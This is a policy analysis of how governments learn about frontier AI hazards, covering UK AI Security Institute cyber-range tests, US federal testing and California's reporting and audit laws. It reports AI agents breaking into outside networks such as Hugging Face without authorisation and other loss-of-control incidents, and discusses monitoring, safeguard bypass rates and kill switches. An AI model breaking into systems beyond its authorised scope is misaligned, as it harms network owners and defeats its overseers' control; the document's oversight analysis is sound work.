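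The small number of developers also limits what officials can learn from a year without accidents, even if every company reports honestly. Suppose each reactor or developer has the same independent chance of a certain kind of accident, and none occurs for a year. With 94 reactors, an official could be 95% confident that the annual chance is below about 3% per reactor, but with 15 developers, the limit would be about 18% per developer.

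However, the scarcity of accidents makes the nuclear example more relevant. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that the NRC would learn little by waiting for them, so Congress required operators to report defects that could cause one. The American state laws on AI mostly require a report only after serious harm. This resembles the practice the NRC's auditors criticised, in which operators assumed they had nothing to report unless an event had occurred. A frontier AI register would need reports of near misses even more than the NRC does, because it would draw on fewer companies.

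Having few developers also makes checking easier. ECHA has to sample because it cannot examine 90,000 dossiers in depth, but a regulator with 15 companies could read every filing and question each company about the details. It could also station inspectors at every company, as some have proposed for AI laboratories. These inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who know what a failed pump looks like and can compare the operator's account with control room logs. However, one unreliable filer would matter more, because if the company with the most capable model reported badly, the register would be wrong about the model officials most need to understand.

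The German sample's failure rate, a quarter of entries, is a poor basis for predicting how many AI filings will fail. REACH asks for specific studies, which gives companies many ways to fall short. SB 53 is much easier to satisfy because it lets developers choose their tests. Every AI filing could comply with the law and still give officials less information about the hazard than a chemical dossier with several failed entries.

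## What does a government learn by testing models itself?

Frontier AI companies have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors, so officials who want their own evidence mostly have to get access to a model and test it. The UK has done this since 2023 and publishes some of its results. The United States also tests models before release, but much of the process it set up in June 2026 is classified.

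### The UK's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament gives it powers over companies. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

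Leading companies voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. For some tests, they provide a version with its safeguards disabled so testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

### The December 2026 result

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI warned at the time that its ranges were easier targets than real networks. It also expected models to do better with more computing power.

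AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. On 1 December it published results from the hardest so far, called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this range with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger security than earlier ranges and lacks the weak path that builders had planted in them, so a model has to find an unintended way in.

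The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Both Astra models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

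GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If the runs were independent, an official could be 95% confident that it would break into this network at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs, so an official should find out how many there were and why they stopped before treating the two models as equally reliable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, but the newer model needed less than 40% of the time and money. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost less than $17,000.

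#### What the caveats change

The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. But running without safeguards is fairly realistic for the hazard in the register entry. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in the July tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a thief who stole a model's weights could try to remove any safeguards that remained.

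Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took more than 15 hours, which might give an alert security team time to notice the intruder and shut it out. The models would therefore probably succeed less often against a company with good round-the-clock monitoring, and at closer to the tested rate against one without it.

A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start. This makes the absolute success rate less certain, because some runs might have failed without the extra access. The error affects the comparison between models less. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed every time, the error cannot explain why its successors got in.

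The result has already affected official advice. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. But Zero Energy can now show little about the next model beyond how quickly and cheaply it breaks in. AISI took five months to build the range. At the rate METR has measured, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 2.6-fold in that time, so AISI has to design each test for models more capable than any it can try the test on.

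### What the US government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the federal body that tests AI models. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration started this work, partly following Britain's example.

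In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directs officials to develop a classified way to measure advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass that threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework. A developer may ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

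A common federal benchmark could give officials a single measure of capability for every developer that takes part, which none of the reporting laws provides. But the order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities, and only people with clearance can see the results. Even developers may learn little about how officials evaluate their models. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's response and gives developers little scope to challenge a decision that their model is covered.

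The government also showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that the department was concerned that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Officials badly need such judgements about safeguards for a register, but the public cannot see how good the evidence for this one was.

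Journalists have found out little about how the framework operates. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern about the framework's lack of transparency. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A classified federal register could use the test results, but officials in Sacramento or London would have to ask for them and might not know which models the government had tested.

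### The register entry, filled in twice

OpenAI's Astra models are a good choice for filling in the blank entry, because both the developer and a government have published evidence about them. The middle column of the table uses OpenAI's published safety documents, the outside testing it arranged, and the incident reports that the laws produced in 2026. The last column adds the UK government's own findings.

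| Field | From developers' filings alone | With government evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A frontier model breaks into outside computer networks without human direction | Same |
| Models concerned | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both rated "Critical" for cyber capability by OpenAI; other companies' models on their own scales | Same, with evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is much weaker |
| Capability evidence | OpenAI's rating; GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges set by Irregular, a testing company | Both Astra models broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, with safeguards off, no defenders and extra starting access |
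| Safeguards | GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help | No change |
| Incidents so far | California: none. EU: notices from OpenAI and Anthropic | No change; the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks, but these belong in another entry |
| Likelihood | Empty | Empty until officials make a judgement |
| Impact | Empty | Empty until officials make a judgement |
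| Confidence | Low to moderate for capability; low for the rest | High for capability under the test conditions; low for the rest |
| Date | Model releases in September and November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

**Capability evidence** improves most, but less than the table might suggest. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold either by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's rating, but Zero Energy is one simulated network, so it fits the second criterion better than the first.

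An official who believed OpenAI in September would have reached the right conclusion about GPT-6 Astra almost three months before AISI published its results. A government test adds more information when a developer reports good news. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, and officials had only the company's reasons for believing that until AISI tested the model on one range and it failed. That failure is still only weak evidence of safety.

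The two sets of results also show that comparisons across tests can be misleading. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, produced with OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, so the newer model solved about 2.5 times as many. On AISI's range, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while the newer model succeeded in every completed run. Both results can be accurate because Irregular used challenges of varied difficulty, while AISI tested whether a model could complete one long attack. If OpenAI reported the first result and a competitor reported the second, the competitor would appear to have improved much more.

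AISI can avoid this problem by running the same range on every company's models. It has done so on older ranges to compare open-weight models with closed ones. On Zero Energy, it has published results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. For now, the entry cannot include a ranking of Astra against Anthropic's or Google's best models on the hardest test available.

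The entry should now have a separate **confidence** rating for each row of evidence. Officials have good evidence that the Astra models can break into a hardened network, but they still have only OpenAI's own claims about how well the safeguards work. If the entry had a single rating, a minister may assume that high confidence in the capability test applies to the safeguards too.

#### Why the likelihood field stays empty

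AISI told the models to break in and measured whether they could. The register entry is about models that break in without being told to, so officials also need to know how often models try to do so unprompted. Some evidence comes from OpenAI, which reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent. Outsiders cannot repeat that simulation without OpenAI's data.

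Suppose agents carry out *N* long tasks a year while connected to outside networks. If they try, unprompted, to break into a well-defended network in a share *q* of those tasks, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is about 1 − e^(−*Nqs*), assuming the tasks are independent.

Suppose *N* is one million and *s* is 0.8, close to the lower limit for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The chance of a break-in is about 55% if agents try once in every million tasks, and about 0.8% if they try once in every hundred million. On the UK scale, applied to a single year, the first would score 5 and the second 2.

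The test still matters, because an *s* near zero would have kept the chance low in both cases. But only the developer has good data on *N* and *q*, especially for agents that work inside the company. Officials could give a high likelihood score to another break-in like July's, since several have already happened. They have much less evidence for scoring a worse scenario, such as an agent shutting down a hospital network. The simulated company had no patients or customers, so the test provides no data for estimating the impact.

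#### What the NCSC knows from attacks

Governments also learn about AI from victims of cyberattacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open-weight models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and at lower cost.

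Developers would have trouble supplying this information, especially about open-weight models. It would fit well in a register entry on criminals who use AI, but it contributes little to the entry on unprompted break-ins, because a person chose to carry out the attacks it describes.

### How independent is the testing?

AISI chooses its own tests and doesn't answer to the companies, so its results are independent in the sense that matters most for accuracy. But it depends on the companies for access to their models. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to selected American organisations without submitting it to AISI. Jones reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at around the same time.

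On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would not get to test these first either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan reports that a senior official told Politico the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim for Washington, but the request meant that a British official filling in a register depended on the decisions of a foreign government as well as the companies.

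The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. The interruption lasted about five weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1, longer than the 30 days of early access that the American framework offers.

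A testing body that needs a developer's permission may also hesitate to embarrass that developer. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The December result suggests that AISI can still publish uncomfortable findings, although this one agreed with OpenAI's own rating. AISI's independence would face a harder test if it found a dangerous ability that the developer had denied.

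The EU has a legal power to evaluate models without this kind of permission, and any government can download an open-weight model. The UK has no such power, so it still needs permission to test closed models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November, lists statutory powers for model access, controls on internal deployment and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law.

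#### Which models and hazards the tests reach

According to Constantin, AISI spent four days in mid-November testing GPT-6.2 Astra, about a week before OpenAI launched it. A developer can change a model or its safeguards after testing ends, including after release. Officials need the developer to tell them about those changes so they know whether an old result still applies.

Voluntary testing also mostly covers models that companies are preparing to release. A government that tested every public model before launch could still know nothing about an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, unless the company chose to share it or had to report that it existed.

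Government tests also cover a narrow range of hazards. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the June order covers only cyber capabilities. AISI studies a wider range of risks, but some questions in a register are hard to answer by running a model. METR, for example, needed interviews and internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A government tester with access only to the finished model could measure its skill at research tasks, but not how much the company's work depended on it.

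#### What officials still need from developers

A government laboratory could check some of OpenAI's safeguard claims directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that set itself, so AISI could write a different one and see whether the newer model still does better. But OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors for abuse across conversations. Testers cannot learn from a few test accounts how many real users the company has flagged, how many dangerous ones it has missed, or which safeguards its staff have switched off.

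The US government seems to have reached a similar view. It has its own classified testing process and more power over American developers than any other government, yet President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Testing can show that a model is able to break into a network, but officials still need someone to report when a model has done so.

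A dispute in the British Parliament shows how much can depend on a company's willingness to share information. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's study. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and said that Anthropic greatly valued its work with AISI. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in private.

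## What do the main proposals add to developer reporting?

Most proposals to improve on developers' reports would have someone outside the company check them. Supporters disagree about who should check them, whether a company may refuse, and whether the government may read the findings. California is the best place to follow this argument because its governor, legislators and AI companies have all made detailed proposals.

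### Disclosure first

Supporters of SB 53's approach start from an "evidence dilemma", a term used in *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law. Because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see reporting duties as a way out, because the reports supply evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

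The 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues adds that early choices are hard to undo, and uses the development of the internet as an example. If a state required every company to report its score on one test, the industry might still be building its safety work around that test long after it stopped being informative.

Besides disclosure, Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, and they wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. SB 53 protects some employees but sets no standards for the reports' content. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the law also gives evaluators no protection from retaliation.

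Their advice on incident reports was to decide what a threshold is for before choosing one, and to keep a way of changing it later, including by replacing the measure altogether. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident relies mostly on deaths, injuries and very large losses. That makes sense if the state wants to learn about disasters, but to learn how models escape their developers' control, it would do better to ask whether a model accessed a system without permission, whatever the damage.

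A wider definition would produce many more reports. If 15 developers each reported 80 losses of control, roughly the number California alleges for OpenAI, the Office of Emergency Services would have 1,200 reports to read, and most of them might be trivial. *Trust but Verify* lists triage, or sorting reports by urgency, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The office could accept a one-line entry for most losses of control and ask for a full account only when a model reached a system outside the company. Existing regulators could handle some of the follow-up, and Bommasani and colleagues think they may be able to act on many reports without new powers over AI.

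A weakness of this case is that SB 53 has so far relied much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to question a developer, and the law produced no incident report on the Hugging Face break-in. Singer, a lead writer of both reports, and his co-authors respond in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is a first step. They ask California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Outsiders also need a written claim before they can check it, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework. This is a good defence of mandatory frameworks, but a weaker one of the incident reports, because the state set the reporting threshold too high and received nothing to check.

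### Mandatory verification

Other reformers think a company's account of its own safety is weak evidence until an outsider has examined it. Brundage and co-authors from more than two dozen organisations (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, said in November that the companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

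#### The audit that California almost had

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo annual third-party audits from 2026, according to the bill tracker Legiplex. The Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted audit report. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom objected to the bill because it imposed stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was deployed in high-risk settings. His objection has looked weaker since July, because OpenAI had not deployed the model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

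#### SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set up a profession of AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Once designated, they must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, funding and any changes in how they are run.

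SB 813 does not require the verifiers to report what they find, so an official who read every report the bill requires could learn how they test for dangerous hacking skills but not how any model scored.

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given the state more information. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Attorney General would originally have designated private bodies to certify models. Judges would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later version had a state commission designate the verifiers instead. Both versions required annual reports on whether existing safeguards were adequate for observed and potential risks, which would have been useful for a register. Legislators dropped those reports, and on 24 August they also removed the commission and the safety standards it would have written.

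AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company uses to comply with state law. The public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. But the auditor gives the audit report to the company, and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not mention a copy for the state. The digest also shows that legislators relaxed a rule on auditor independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law bars this only during the audit.

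Neither law gives officials anything as useful as the unredacted report that the Attorney General could have requested under SB 1047.

#### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* tells the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to finish the work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. It also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four possible changes to the law:

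- placing verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- having verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as those large developers had recently reported.

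*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The kill switch proposal matters least for a register. Checks on filings would improve the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, and a wider definition of an incident could produce the first entries in California's incident field.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, report more kinds of incident, and disclose more about their use of AI to automate AI research. In an emergency, the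 state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

If legislators adopted all these recommendations and officials received the test results, California could compare developers against the same standard and would have outside evidence on unreleased models. But the recommendations have no legal force. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers rather than wait.

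#### Are there competent auditors to hire?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 as premature. It argued that methods for auditing AI are still developing and that California had not yet decided which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. SB 813 also does not require verifiers to have minimum experience, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts might therefore trust a weak verifier too much because the state had designated it. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against AB 1405, warning at a hearing that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary.

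*SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Anthropic's 2024 answer to this kind of objection. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the right standards and that the way to find them was to build a prototype testing system and learn from it.

The trade association is right that a state designation could give too much assurance, but this objection applies less to audits of plain facts. Auditors don't need a mature science of AI evaluation to check whether a company ran the tests it described, how many attempts it gave the model, and whether it left out bad results. Those facts alone would improve the register's confidence ratings.

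### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

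There is a good case for adding to developer reporting, because models can now do damage before their release and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring during the July tests.

But if California required monitoring without changing its definition of a critical safety incident, another developer could detect an identical break-in and lawfully not tell the state. OpenAI's request would add information to a register only if California also adopted the wider definition that Newsom's order asked the agency to consider.

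Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring technology, and their work would slow down. OpenAI has described its own new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had written to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

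Legislators could answer much of this objection by applying the duty only to large frontier developers, though that would leave out well-funded start-ups with no sales. They could instead apply it to every frontier developer, since a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford to monitor the resulting model. Kimura accepts that the rules could be necessary even if they favour OpenAI.

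Anthropic's proposal concentrates on outside evaluation. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, with the power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the framework Anthropic published with the essay, developers would have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models. It would then say in a published review whether the evidence was adequate, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagreed with the company's overall assessment of each risk.

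METR already does a similar review for Anthropic voluntarily. A legal requirement would give officials such a review for every covered developer, including those that would never invite one. A published disagreement about the level of risk would be very useful for the register's confidence field. Officials would still depend on the evaluator's public account unless the law also let them see the unredacted report.

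The table compares what officials would learn from each proposal.

| Proposal | New information for the state | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Unredacted annual audit report, if the Attorney General asked for it | Vetoed in 2024; audits would have started in 2026 |
| SB 813 | Verifiers' methods, funding and qualifications | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; the executive order moved this to 1 May 2027 |
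| AB 1405 | Details of registered auditors and complaints about them | Registry due by 1 January 2029; the executive order moved this to 1 December 2027 |
| November 2026 recommendations | More incident reports; possibly test results against a state standard, including for unreleased models | Needs legislation |
| OpenAI's request | Little, unless developers must also report what their monitoring finds | Needs legislation |
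| Anthropic's framework | Published outside reviews of every covered developer's risk report | Needs legislation; evaluations would begin within six months of enactment |

### The case against more state reporting

The Business Software Alliance also argues that California's rules could diverge from international standards and make the state an outlier. The number of separate regimes is growing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects more to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

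The states have taken some steps to limit the duplication. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits a company has already undergone for similar requirements elsewhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a federal incident reporting standard to replace their own. Duplicate incident reports also seem to add little work, because a developer could send Illinois nearly the same text it wrote for New York. Duplicate audits would cost much more, so duplication is a stronger objection to mandatory verification than to reporting.

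#### One federal system

OpenAI supported the two audit laws Newsom signed, and on the day he signed them it called on Congress to set "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for institutions that can take in new evidence and update their standards. A single federal office could count each incident once and combine companies' reports with classified test results that no state can see.

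The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint's third-party audits and comparable transparency reports would both work only after the government had put other things in place. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also proposes a federal system and would require independent bodies to verify that developers meet its standards.

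Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory federal vetting, but warns that vetting has little value if the result depends on a developer's relationship with the White House. Its example is the June order against Anthropic. The government lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe, and took no similar action over an OpenAI model with comparable abilities. At the end of September, top AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. Newsom wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. That seems safer for anyone who needs the information, since a federal law that replaced the state duties with weaker ones would leave officials with less information than they have now.

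#### Keeping the information safe

A government archive of detailed results on hacking, weapons and unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. Anthropic raised a related concern when it refused to give Byrne's committee the unredacted METR study. California's exemptions from its public records law would not protect the archive from hackers.

Officials can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material on site instead of collecting it, as Illinois's rule allows. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators to copy or keep confidential information. SB 813 requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses among the grounds for suspending a verifier. A register also doesn't need most of the raw material. An entry needs a test's result, its conditions and the name of whoever checked it, but not the code for a working attack.

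#### Reports that nobody can use

The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear what will happen after companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The office is mainly a disaster agency, with more experience of wildfires and earthquakes than of AI agents. If its staff cannot tell a serious report from a trivial one, receiving more reports will not help, and the public may assume that someone is supervising the companies when nobody is.

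### Can the state build its own expertise?

SB 813 relies on private organisations for technical skill. Americans for Responsible Innovation would build that skill inside government, and illustrates this with an imaginary company called Unicorn. Federal examiners spend two years with the company and learn which of its safety evaluations are rigorous and which are perfunctory. When an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, the chief examiner notices and asks why. An annual auditor might never learn of the change, because the written result could look the same.

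The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office have each hired dozens of technical staff, which answers the usual objection that governments cannot hire such people. California has hired far fewer so far, and it competes with AI developers for them. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, but two of his co-authors have joined developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie guide, has gone to OpenAI.

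A government that relied on private verifiers would still need its own experts to decide which verifiers are competent and, later, to notice when one accepts a poor answer.

### Who chooses the verifier?

SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This stops a company from paying extra for a good report, but the company can still hire a different verifier the next year. If the state designated five verifiers and one became known for asking fewer questions, developers would have a reason to prefer it, and the other four would have a reason to ask fewer questions too.

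Public funding would solve this problem, but California could also solve it more cheaply by letting companies keep paying while the state controls the choice of verifier, as Ofcom does with its skilled persons. Newsom's order asked about placing verifiers inside laboratories but did not specify who would select them.

Even an excellent audit adds nothing to a register if only the developer has the findings. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives them to the company.

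### How quickly can the definitions change?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in the statute itself, so only the Legislature can change the definition. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so a wider definition enacted in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, almost 18 months after the Hugging Face break-in. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about thirtyfold in that time. An urgency clause could speed up one amendment, but the Legislature would have to pass another bill to close the next gap.

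An agency can usually act faster than a legislature because it doesn't have to wait for a new bill. New York's AI office can consider new reporting requirements through rulemaking, and SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to review its criteria for verifiers regularly and revise them as technology changes.

Companies could reasonably object that an agency with this power might keep changing what they have to do. That is a serious concern when the agency can shut down a model or cap a line of research, as the November recommendations propose, because a mistake could be very expensive. It is less serious for reporting, because if officials ask for the wrong information, developers write some useless reports until the agency corrects the rule.
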